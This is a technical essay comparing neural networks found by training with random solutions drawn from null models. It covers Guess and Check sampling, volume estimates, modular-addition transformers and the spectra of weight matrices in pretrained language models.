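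Training with several unrelated algorithms is still worthwhile. If their solutions differ in some property, reachability alone cannot explain the difference. If they all depart from the null model in the same way, reachability is a good candidate explanation, but the algorithms might share a bias. For the perceptron, the theorems about stable and online algorithms largely resolve this ambiguity, though they do not cover every efficient algorithm. Isolation alone also does not guarantee that a problem is hard. Gong and Li mention a counterexample, random systems of linear equations over 0 and 1. Gaussian elimination solves these even when their solutions are frozen, because it uses the algebra instead of searching the landscape.

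A stricter null model can separate the two causes. One could require the perceptron to keep working when a few randomly chosen weights flip, which excludes the isolated solutions in the same way that weight noise favoured balance in the two-weight network. Weighting each solution by the number of others near it has a similar effect. Any remaining misfit is better evidence about the particular algorithm, but the modeller must also choose how many flips the network has to tolerate.

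Reachability also affects sampling from the null model. Picking weights at random until a network fits is feasible for small multilayer classifiers, but here it would take about 2ᴾ attempts. El Alaoui and Gamarnik have proved that no stable algorithm can sample the solutions of the symmetric version even approximately uniformly, at any load. A sampler that starts at the trained solution and moves in small steps through other solutions will stay inside the dense cluster. Its samples will resemble the trained network, so the network will appear to match the null model when it doesn't.

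## Small classifiers drawn at random until they fit the data

The most direct way to sample the null model is to draw every weight from the reference measure, check whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and discard it if it doesn't. This is rejection sampling, known as Guess and Check in work on neural networks. The networks that pass are independent draws from the null model with the exact task constraint. Because the method has no starting point, it cannot get stuck near a trained network.

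### The cost of guessing

If a random network's n yes-or-no outputs behave like fair coin flips, they all match the correct labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 20 labels, finding a network that fits takes 2²⁰ draws on average, or about a million. A computer that checks 10,000 networks per second would need under two minutes for 20 labels, but about three and a half years for 40.

The architecture changes these odds because a random network's labels, unlike coin flips, are not independent. Suppose the examples are ten images of a 0 and ten of a 7. If random networks give nearly the same output for every 0 and nearly the same output for every 7, only two independent labels have to be right, and a quarter of the draws succeed. But if they give nearly the same output for all twenty images, they put them all in one class and almost never succeed.

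In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) measured the chance that several small image classifiers with randomly drawn weights would fit the training data. Widening the layers did not change this chance, but adding layers lowered it. They used at most 32 training images because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of images.

### Do random solutions generalise?

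A network generalises if it also classifies new examples correctly. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Any reasonable search would then probably find a good solution. In the terms used here, generalisation would be typical structure, and gradient descent would contribute little to it.

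In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared random solutions with those found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using far more data than rejection sampling could handle. The task was to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images, repeated the training a million times, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of labels, yet the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the training runs and 90% of the random solutions. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random solutions.

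Mingard and colleagues generated the random solutions with an approximation that treats the network's layers as infinitely wide. In that limit, a random network's outputs for different images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so a formula gives the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known. For this comparison, they required the training outputs to be close to +1 or −1, whereas Guess and Check requires only the right sign.

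Requiring an exact output instead of just the right sign can change the result a great deal. Suppose the outputs for a training image and a similar test image each have a standard deviation of 1 across random networks, with a correlation of 0.9. Among networks whose training output has the right sign, 86% also label the test image correctly. Among networks whose training output is exactly 1, 98% do. The stricter constraint also makes the result depend on weight scale again. If larger weights raise both standard deviations to 10, the 98% falls to 58%, while the 86% stays the same. Mingard and colleagues also tested the sign constraint, with a further approximation, and still found a strong correlation between the two sets of probabilities, though a looser one.

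Rejection sampling doesn't require infinite width or target values. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used it on small training sets, reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and proposed the volume hypothesis based on these results. Slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the set-up. The network was LeNet, an early image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets held 2 to 32 images from two classes. The random solutions' good accuracy was surprising because LeNet can fit such a set perfectly while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

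However, Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within groups with similar training loss, computed after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD performs much better without this grouping, because most networks that pass Guess and Check have a higher loss. Grouping by loss adds a constraint to the null model, which limits the comparison to random networks that fit the data unusually well.

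### Width, depth and the starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and found a second problem. LeNet's outputs are large when its weights are drawn between −1 and 1, so the loss is close to zero as soon as SGD classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then vanish and the network stops improving. They therefore also started SGD from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use.

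Each method produced 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified the same 16 images of 0s and 7s. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. SGD averaged 83.6% from the large starting weights and 96.3% from the standard ones, so a test with only the large weights would have suggested that SGD adds almost nothing. The null model was the same in both comparisons because, as in the perceptron, rescaling the weights does not change the classifications.

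Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that had already passed Guess and Check. Training improved test accuracy in almost all cases, even though these networks already made no training errors. Solutions that generalise as well as the trained ones must therefore be rare among all solutions to this small task.

Peleg and Hein also varied the architecture. Increasing the width improved generalisation in networks trained with SGD but hardly changed the accuracy of random solutions, so the benefit of width came from the training algorithm. Adding layers made random solutions worse, while SGD solutions either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when there is plenty of data, and Guess and Check is impossible with that much data.

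Chiang and colleagues had reported that random solutions improve with width, but that result depended on how they normalised the loss. Peleg and Hein instead divided each network's output by an estimate of how steeply it can change with the input, which relates the loss to the distance between an image and the decision boundary. Among networks with similar normalised loss, accuracy was lower in wider networks. Average accuracy over all random solutions, which requires no normalisation, was flat across widths.

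### Why extra weights need not hurt

These experiments did not explain why random solutions to a problem with thousands of free weights do better than chance. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, offer an explanation based on redundant weights. They assume that some narrow network, the teacher, produces the correct labels, and that Guess and Check draws much wider networks of the same depth. Let p be the probability that a single draw computes the same function as the teacher.

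If a random draw is a copy of the teacher with probability p, the search takes at most about 1/p draws on average, because a copy of the teacher always fits the data. The search therefore tests roughly 1/p functions, all drawn without looking at the data. A function with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Once N is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε, probably none of the candidates with an error rate above ε fits, so the function that passes probably has an error rate of at most ε.

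For example, suppose the teacher has 10 inputs and 2 hidden neurons, the guessed network has the same inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. A guessed network copies the teacher if two of its hidden neurons have the teacher's weights and the other 98 have an output weight of zero. That fixes 120 weights. The other 980, which feed the disconnected neurons, can take any value, so p is at least 3⁻¹²⁰. By the theorem, about 1,400 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence. A standard bound that counts all 1,100 weights requires about 12,000.

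The theorem doesn't conflict with the results of Peleg and Hein, because it gives no guarantee with 16 images. Its relevance to large networks depends on whether a narrow enough teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that their bound would match the test error of ResNet-18, a standard network for classifying photographs, if a teacher with an eighth of ResNet-18's width and about 241,000 parameters could do the task, but nobody knows whether such a teacher exists.

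The main version of the theorem requires weights with a limited number of values, because an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero when weights are real-valued. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) extends the result to deep networks of rectified linear neurons with weights uniform over an interval, by counting networks close enough to a copy. If a teacher of width w and depth d exists, random solutions of width W and depth D have an error rate of at most about wdWD/n for n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The full network has roughly W²D weights, so when the teacher is small, this bound is much tighter than one based on the number of weights. The theorem also allows some wrong training labels, which the random network has to fit as well. But when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is about W times that share, so for a width of 100 it is informative only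 if fewer than about 1% are wrong.

These are upper bounds, and a random solution can still be worse than a trained one. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that this happens in matrix factorisation. There, a network's weight matrices multiply to give one matrix, and the task is to recover a simple matrix from incomplete measurements. As the network gets wider, Guess and Check gets worse, until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds in such cases.

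In a very wide two-layer linear network, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum over many hidden neurons. The entries are therefore almost independent Gaussians, and the known ones carry almost no information about the missing ones. A product of many random matrices is instead close to rank one, meaning that its rows are all nearly multiples of a single row, so a few entries largely determine the rest. This fits the second theorem of Alexander and colleagues, that for linear networks with a suitable normalisation, Guess and Check improves with depth until it is perfect.

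Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers. The target matrix here is low-rank, so a bias towards low-rank products helps, but it may not help with images. I doubt that any general rule about width and depth will hold unless it specifies the kind of task.

### Estimating volumes with larger training sets

The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001, can estimate volumes far too small for rejection sampling to find. It sorts weight settings into bins, for instance by training and test accuracy, and takes a random walk through the weights. It accepts a step from one bin to another with probability min(1, g/g′), where g and g′ are its current volume estimates for the old and new bins. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current bin by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there. When the walk has visited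 all bins about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied a version of this method to arithmetic, real-world tables, image recognition and language modelling. They defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test performance. They confined the weights to a box, which makes the reference measure uniform. For each training loss, they could then find the test performance with the greatest volume and compare it with the test performance of trained networks.

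At low training loss, these high-entropy states generally did as well as trained networks or better. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an earlier study using the same approach, found that trained networks did much worse than the typical state at equal training loss. If typical solutions outperform trained ones, gradient descent makes generalisation worse, which is a stronger claim than the volume hypothesis.

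The largest networks do not support this stronger claim. Yang and colleagues sampled networks with up to a million parameters, but the largest performed a regression on spiral-shaped data, and there the advantage over Adam, a common variant of SGD, disappeared. In the language task they sampled only the final part of the network, which turns its internal responses into an output, so that experiment shows little about random language models. The published version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), describes the advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks. That agrees with Peleg and Hein, who found that width helps SGD but not random solutions.

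Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the studies disagreed because Peleg and Hein used tiny training sets and Yang and colleagues used much larger ones. They applied the Wang–Landau algorithm to networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. Some runs took more than 600 hours. The table gives the test accuracy of their smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among solutions with no training errors. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images.

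| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

More data generally narrowed the gap, with a few exceptions. In the deeper network on MNIST, for instance, gradient descent's lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This reconciliation is plausible, but trained networks still led by at least 5 points in every comparison.

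The gap can also shrink without trained networks becoming more typical. Pakman and colleagues found that random solutions cluster more tightly around their most common accuracy as the training set grows. A 10-point lead with 600 training images could therefore be rarer among random solutions than a 25-point lead with 30 images.

Wang–Landau sampling also moves in small steps, here flips of three to nine weights, so it could miss isolated solutions like those of the binary perceptron. This is less of a concern here because the walk could pass through networks with up to five training errors, and the training sets were small for the number of weights. In a binary perceptron with 76,000 weights and 600 random patterns, flipping a single weight would cause one or two errors on average, and about a quarter of flips would cause none. Four independent runs of one experiment also gave similar curves,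 though they could all have missed the same solutions.

### Accuracy and internal structure

These studies compared random and trained networks by their accuracy, loss, labels on test images and, in Peleg and Hein's case, distances to the decision boundary. These measures all describe the function a network computes. None of the studies compared hidden neurons or weight patterns, and even a perfect match in function would not show that these are similar, just as it did not in the two-weight network. The volume hypothesis could therefore be true without showing that any particular circuit in a trained network is typical.

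Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that random solutions are biased towards sparse internal representations, since the copies of the teacher in their proof leave most neurons disconnected. But the proof uses these copies only to bound p, and a network that passes Guess and Check need not be such a copy. Buzaglo and colleagues also tested the idea in a simple linear model whose correct solution has one nonzero component. Random solutions became sparser only when the model had more than two or three layers.

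*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a later study from Yang and colleagues' group, concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. An optimiser based on Wang–Landau sampling removed this delay and found solutions that generalised despite large weights. Generalisation therefore did not require small weights in that setting, although weight norm is a very coarse measure of structure.

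Researchers could compare the internals of networks that pass Guess and Check with those of trained networks, but a fair comparison would need a stricter constraint than fitting the training labels. The random LeNets scored 82.8% and the trained ones 96.3%, so any internal difference might just reflect the trained networks' better performance. Keeping only random networks that also reach 96% on new images would remove that explanation, but would require many more draws.

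With so few images, the null model also contains very little structure to compare. If one random network in 65,536 classifies 16 images correctly, keeping only those networks lowers the entropy relative to the reference measure by 16 bits. When the reference measure draws the weights independently, the reductions for the individual weights cannot add up to more than that. Spread evenly over 10,000 weights, 16 bits is less than 0.002 bits per weight, the same as shifting the mean of a Gaussian weight by about a twentieth of its standard deviation. The random solutions therefore look almost exactly like untrained networks, and nearly any regularity across many of a trained LeNet's weights would count as atypical.

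## Transformers trained to add modulo a prime

The random LeNets were so close to untrained networks that comparing their internals with those of trained networks would reveal little. Modular addition makes a better test, because researchers know in detail how trained networks do it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

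A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, keeps one vector for each token, which here is a number or an "=" sign. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. An attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of the transformed vectors of that token and those before it, with weights that sum to 1. A feedforward layer then processes each vector separately. Nanda and colleagues used one layer of each kind, with 512 neurons in the feedforward layer. Their network takes "a b =" as input and returns a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

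### How the network adds

The network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k between 1 and 56, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number moves it k full turns around the circle, back to the same point, so numbers with the same remainder modulo 113 share a point. Frequencies from 57 to 112 repeat these circles in the opposite direction.

1. The embedding table, which turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
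2. The attention and feedforward layers combine the two inputs using cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) in the same way and add up the five results.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. One frequency would be enough in principle to identify that answer, but neighbouring points on the circle would score almost as high. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. The table shows this effect when all frequencies have equal weight.

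| Frequencies | Score of the correct answer | Best wrong answer | Gap as a share of the correct score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 only | 1 | 0.998 | 0.15% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 4.92 | 1.7% |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 48% |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 101% |

The evidence for this account is strong. A sum of five such cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and a single frequency explains most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply, but when they removed everything except those five, it fell by 70%.

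### Whether the task requires waves

In an untrained embedding table, the five strongest frequencies hold about a tenth of the total power (the sum of squares), whereas six frequencies hold nearly all of it in the trained table. The trained network is therefore far from the reference measure, but the task constraint might explain the difference.

The task does not force the network to use waves, because four rectified linear neurons can do it without circles. If the embedding places the numbers on a line, the network can compute the ordinary sum s = a + b. The difference between the outputs of two neurons, max(0, s − 112) − max(0, s − 113), is 0 when s is at most 112 and 1 otherwise. Subtracting 113 times this difference from s gives the remainder r. If each candidate answer c has the logit 2cr − c², the correct answer always has the largest logit. Computing these logits takes two more neurons,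 one for s and one for a constant.

It leads by only 1, however, while the logits are in the thousands. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied which networks have the largest margin relative to the size of their weights, where the margin is the smallest gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one. For networks with a single hidden layer whose neurons square their input, they proved that every neuron of a maximum-margin network has a single frequency and that its input and output weights are pure cosines.

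The proof depends on a neuron's average contribution to the margin, which is a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies three weights at the same frequency, and the limit on the neuron's size restricts the sum of the squared weights. Spreading the weights evenly over n frequencies therefore divides the contribution by √n, so a neuron contributes most when it uses only one frequency. Morwani and colleagues also construct a lookup table with two neurons per input pair, which always gives the right answer but has no preferred frequencies. For 113 numbers, its margin is 7.6 times smaller than the maximum, even when its weights are balanced as well as possible.

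Small weight scales favour the smallest solutions, as in the earlier examples, so single-frequency neurons are plausibly typical at those scales if the null model requires a fixed margin. The theorem uses a different norm from the sum of squares in a Gaussian reference measure, but Morwani and colleagues also trained rectified linear networks with a penalty on the sum of squares. The neurons in those networks had about 90% of their power at one frequency. Nobody knows whether waves are typical at larger weight scales.

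Maximum margin does not explain why the transformer uses only five frequencies, since the theorem requires all 56. The transformer's embedding table may explain it. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse a network in which an embedding table feeds a hidden layer. Minimising the squared weights of this network penalises the sum of the singular values of the product of the embedding and hidden-layer matrices. This penalty favours low rank, and each additional frequency adds to the rank. The explanation is tentative because their network has no attention and they do not count its frequencies.

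### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' method resembles reading a clock, since it adds two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found signs of another method in transformers with constant attention, which give every token the same weight. These networks average the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

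The midpoint lies at half the required angle. The feedforward layer doubles the angle, and can do so using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The logit for c is then |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), whereas the clock's logit lacks the first factor. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. It works badly when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. At frequency 1, for example, two numbers that differ by 56 give a first factor of 0.014, so the answer depends mostly on the other frequencies.

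Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1 on how little the correct logit depends on a − b, with higher scores meaning less dependence. A typical pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical clock network 0.85. As they moved attention from constant to fully learned, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed their strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had line-like embeddings, with the numbers in a rearranged order.

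Two later papers dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Neurons with the same frequency respond to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers. In a pizza network with modulus 59, for instance, neurons of frequency 15 favoured answers about four apart. The correct answer is the one favoured by every group of neurons.

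In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the neurons of each frequency, including those in clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both kinds of network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc characteristic of the pizza. They conclude that the pure clock does not arise in practice.

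I find the shared disc convincing, but the logits still differ. Whether the algorithms count as the same depends on which measurement one compares, and anyone testing against a null model would have to make the same choice. Either way, the difference is poor evidence of training-specific structure, because constant and learned attention are different architectures with different solution sets. Each therefore needs its own null model.

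### Why 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52?

Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 113, keeps sums correct because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). If we reorder the rows of a trained network's embedding and output tables to match, the new network does the task equally well with the same weights in different places. A wave of frequency k becomes one of frequency 3k, so 14 turns into 42, and 42 into 126, which is equivalent to 13. For any two nonzero frequencies, some multiplier turns one into the other.

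A reference measure that draws the weights independently from one distribution is unchanged by the reordering, so the null model for the whole task must be symmetric across all 56 frequencies. The distribution of trained networks has the same symmetry if we average over the initial weights and the random choice of training pairs. The optimiser, AdamW, updates every weight by the same rule, so reordering the rows at the start reorders them in the same way at the end. If every network used five frequencies, frequency 14 would appear in 5/56, or about 9%, of networks under either distribution. Symmetry guarantees this agreement, so observing it would not support the null model.

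Gu and colleagues prove a more general version for arbitrary relabellings of inputs and outputs, which match each minimum-norm solution of the original task with one of the same norm for the relabelled task. They also trained networks on ten scrambled versions of addition modulo 97. All 30 runs generalised after delays that varied mostly with the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies from 56, and which set a trained network uses is an accident of the seed and the data split. Such accidents are distinct from both structure that comes from the task and structure that comes from the algorithm. Someone with only one network could mistake them for training-specific structure, because any particular set is extremely improbable under the null model. The exact order of Wolf's 20,000 die throws is also extremely improbable, which is why Jaynes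 compared how often each face came up instead.

The equivalent here is to compare properties that relabelling cannot change, such as the number of frequencies or the share of power in the strongest five. Averaging the power at each frequency over many networks would not work, because the average is flat across all 56 frequencies even if every network uses only five.

But symmetry doesn't make all sets of five equally likely. Multiplication links each set to only 55 others, so the sets form 68,211 separate families. The set 1 to 5 and the rest of its family separate right from wrong answers poorly, as the table above shows, so they need larger weights for the same margin. By a rough estimate, only one random set in ten separates them as well as the set that Nanda and colleagues found. Training from many seeds could show whether training favours some families more than the null model does,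 since one network is no evidence of a preference.

The symmetry also depends on how the input numbers are encoded. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) used an encoding with three frequencies, of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned Fourier features one at a time. Multiplying the numbers changes such an encoding, so the learned frequencies are no longer accidental.

A sampler that starts from a trained network would probably stay near it, as in the binary perceptron. It would keep the same five frequencies, so this accidental choice would look required. Measures of volume around a single solution, such as the learning coefficient, would also leave out the millions of alternatives.

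### Fitting the training pairs or the whole table

The null model for the whole task requires correct answers on all 12,769 pairs. A null model based on the training data would require them only on the 3,830 or so training pairs, so it would also allow networks that memorise those pairs and fail on the rest. The whole-task constraint excludes such networks but still allows a lookup table for all the pairs.

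For much of its training, Nanda and colleagues' network was in the larger solution set but not the smaller one. It fitted the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data, but answered unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000. This delay is the grokking described earlier. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation.

When there are few training pairs, the learning rate can determine whether a network learns a Fourier solution or memorises. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 127. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to Fourier solutions, and 0.005 led to memorisation. Fitting the training pairs therefore does not require a Fourier solution. If the constraint included all pairs, the memorising networks would not satisfy it.

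The choice between the constraints matters less if memorising networks fill little of the volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* estimates how much they fill for one-layer transformers trained on half of the pairs modulo 67. Wang–Landau sampling showed that at low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume also answered the unseen pairs correctly. Networks trained with AdamW were far less accurate on those pairs while they were memorising, but stayed close to the sampled accuracy when the researchers fixed the length of the weight vector at 30.

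In this setting, adding the unseen pairs to the constraint would remove only a small part of the solution set. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 67, the highest-volume networks failed on unseen pairs, so the two null models would differ greatly. The sampler also confined the weights to a box sized to the values that normal training reaches, and a different box might change the relative volumes of networks that generalize and networks that don't.

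Gu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed share of training pairs, the accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches 100% as the modulus grows. So when the weight scale is small and the modulus is large, the training pairs alone should be enough to make generalisation typical. The theorem does not guarantee this for a modulus of 113.

### What typical solutions look like inside

Nobody appears to have computed the full maximum-entropy distribution over weights for a modular-addition transformer. The volume estimates concern loss and accuracy, so they don't show whether typical solutions contain waves. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only memorising circuits and the trigonometric circuit matter for the loss in this task. Even if that is true of trained networks, typical solutions could work differently.

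*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the networks' internals. It takes one network from a Wang–Landau sampler and another trained with AdamW, both with a weight vector of norm 30 and perfect accuracy on unseen pairs modulo 67. For each weight matrix it reports the effective rank, which measures how many directions the matrix uses substantially. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of the sum of all singular values. The last column gives the effective rank for independent Gaussian weights.

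| Matrix | AdamW | Sampled | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention queries | 2.2 | 96.8 | 103 |
| Attention keys | 7.2 | 97.4 | 103 |
| Into the feedforward layer | 48.1 | 116.1 | 124 |
| Out of the feedforward layer | 33.7 | 116.6 | 124 |

By this measure, the sampled network looks almost random, while the AdamW network's query and key matrices use only a few directions. The AdamW network's other two attention matrices have effective ranks of about 35, compared with about 84 in the sampled network. The lower ranks may therefore be structure specific to training. The two networks also differed in accuracy after Zhang and colleagues made them memorise 500 random examples. Accuracy on the original unseen pairs fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the sampled one.

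The comparison covers only one network of each kind, and the sampled one had a higher training loss (about 0.37, compared with 0.14 for the other). A stricter constraint on the loss might lower the typical rank. A high effective rank also does not rule out waves, since a few strong ones could coexist with many weak random directions.

The embedding tables, where waves would be easiest to see, had effective ranks of 68.7 for the sampled network and 63.8 for the network trained with AdamW. But a table for 68 tokens cannot have a rank above 68, so these figures probably include the random entries that Zhang and colleagues added for the memorisation test. Taking the Fourier transform of the original tables for many sampled networks would show whether the null model reproduces the waves.

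## Random-weight baselines for pretrained transformers

Without the task constraint, a null model is easy to compute for a transformer of any size. Suppose we start from a uniform measure and fix only the variance σ² of the weights in a matrix. The only constrained quantity is then the sum of squared weights, so the maximum-entropy density is proportional to exp(−Σw²/(2σ²)), and the weights are independent Gaussians. We used this distribution as the reference measure in earlier examples, but here it is the whole null model.

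### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Researchers usually compare a trained matrix with this null model through its singular values. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n. If the entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ², nearly all the singular values ν lie between

ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m),

and their density between these edges approaches

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²mν).

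This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967. For a square matrix the lower edge is 0 and the upper edge is 2σ√n, so a factor of ν cancels and leaves

P(ν) = √(4σ²n − ν²) / (πσ²n),

which is a quarter-circle when the axes are suitably scaled. With n = 1,024 and σ = 0.02, the singular values run from 0 to 1.28. The largest tenth of them hold 31% of the sum of squares, and the smallest tenth hold less than 0.1%. A 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with the same σ is quite different. Its singular values lie between 0.64 and 1.92, so none are near zero, and the smallest tenth hold about 3% of the sum of squares.

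The Marchenko--Pastur law holds for any independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, as *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) states. So a matrix of random signs has the same limiting spectrum as a Gaussian matrix with the same variance.

### Spectra of trained weights

Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) began a line of work that compares trained networks with this law. They found large departures from it, which *Diffract* (2026) describes as the starting point of a "semi-empirical" theory of heavy-tailed spectra, in which a few singular values are far larger than the rest. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow linked the departures to feature learning in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), since networks trained in the lazy regime keep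 nearly random spectra.

The same three researchers then examined the language models BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024). In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much one token attends to another, the value matrix determines what information moves between them, and the attention-output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. In all three models, the query matrices had singular values well above the law's upper edge, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the law. Some feedforward matrices also had singular values below the lower edge.

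To test whether these outliers were related to language, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and found the main directions in which each layer's inputs varied. They then compared these with the input directions for each singular value. In one feedforward matrix of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, whereas the best match expected by chance in BERT's 768 dimensions is about 0.12. The overlap was much lower between the two ends. This is good evidence that the outliers reflect patterns in the data.

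Agreement with the law is weaker evidence that a matrix has learned nothing. Suppose training adds one pattern, a rank-one matrix with singular value θ, to the random square matrix above. An outlier appears only if θ exceeds σ√n, which is 0.64 here. A pattern with θ = 0.6 produces no outlier, but it supplies nearly half of the output's squared length when the input lies along the pattern's direction. Training also changed Pythia's attention-output matrices, even though their final spectra are nearly random. After 1,000 training steps, their largest directions overlapped with those of the data, but they later lost this overlap.

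The comparison also depends on σ. Staats and colleagues estimate it from all the entries of the trained matrix, so outliers raise the edge used to detect them. If outliers accounted for half the sum of squares in the square example, the estimated edge would rise from 1.28 to 1.81. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) instead uses the median squared singular value, which a few outliers hardly affect, but still calls the threshold approximate because trained weights are not independent Gaussians. Rotating a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so no choice of σ helps detect structure in particular coordinates, and detecting it requires a null derived from symmetry.

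### Removing parts of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues also tested how much Pythia's performance depends on singular values of different sizes. They took one type of matrix at a time, sorted the singular values by size into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in every layer. They then measured the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type. For query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall.

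In the feedforward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt performance more than removing some of the middle groups, which contain larger values. Staats and colleagues point out that these matrices are not square, so all their singular values start well above zero and training can shrink one to suppress a direction. In a square matrix, many singular values are close to zero from the start.

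A further experiment tested BERT on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers removed the smallest tenth of the model's singular values and then fine-tuned it on the questions, its final accuracy stayed within the variation between five seeds. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the same tenth, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and warn that pruning a model after alignment training could erase the alignment.

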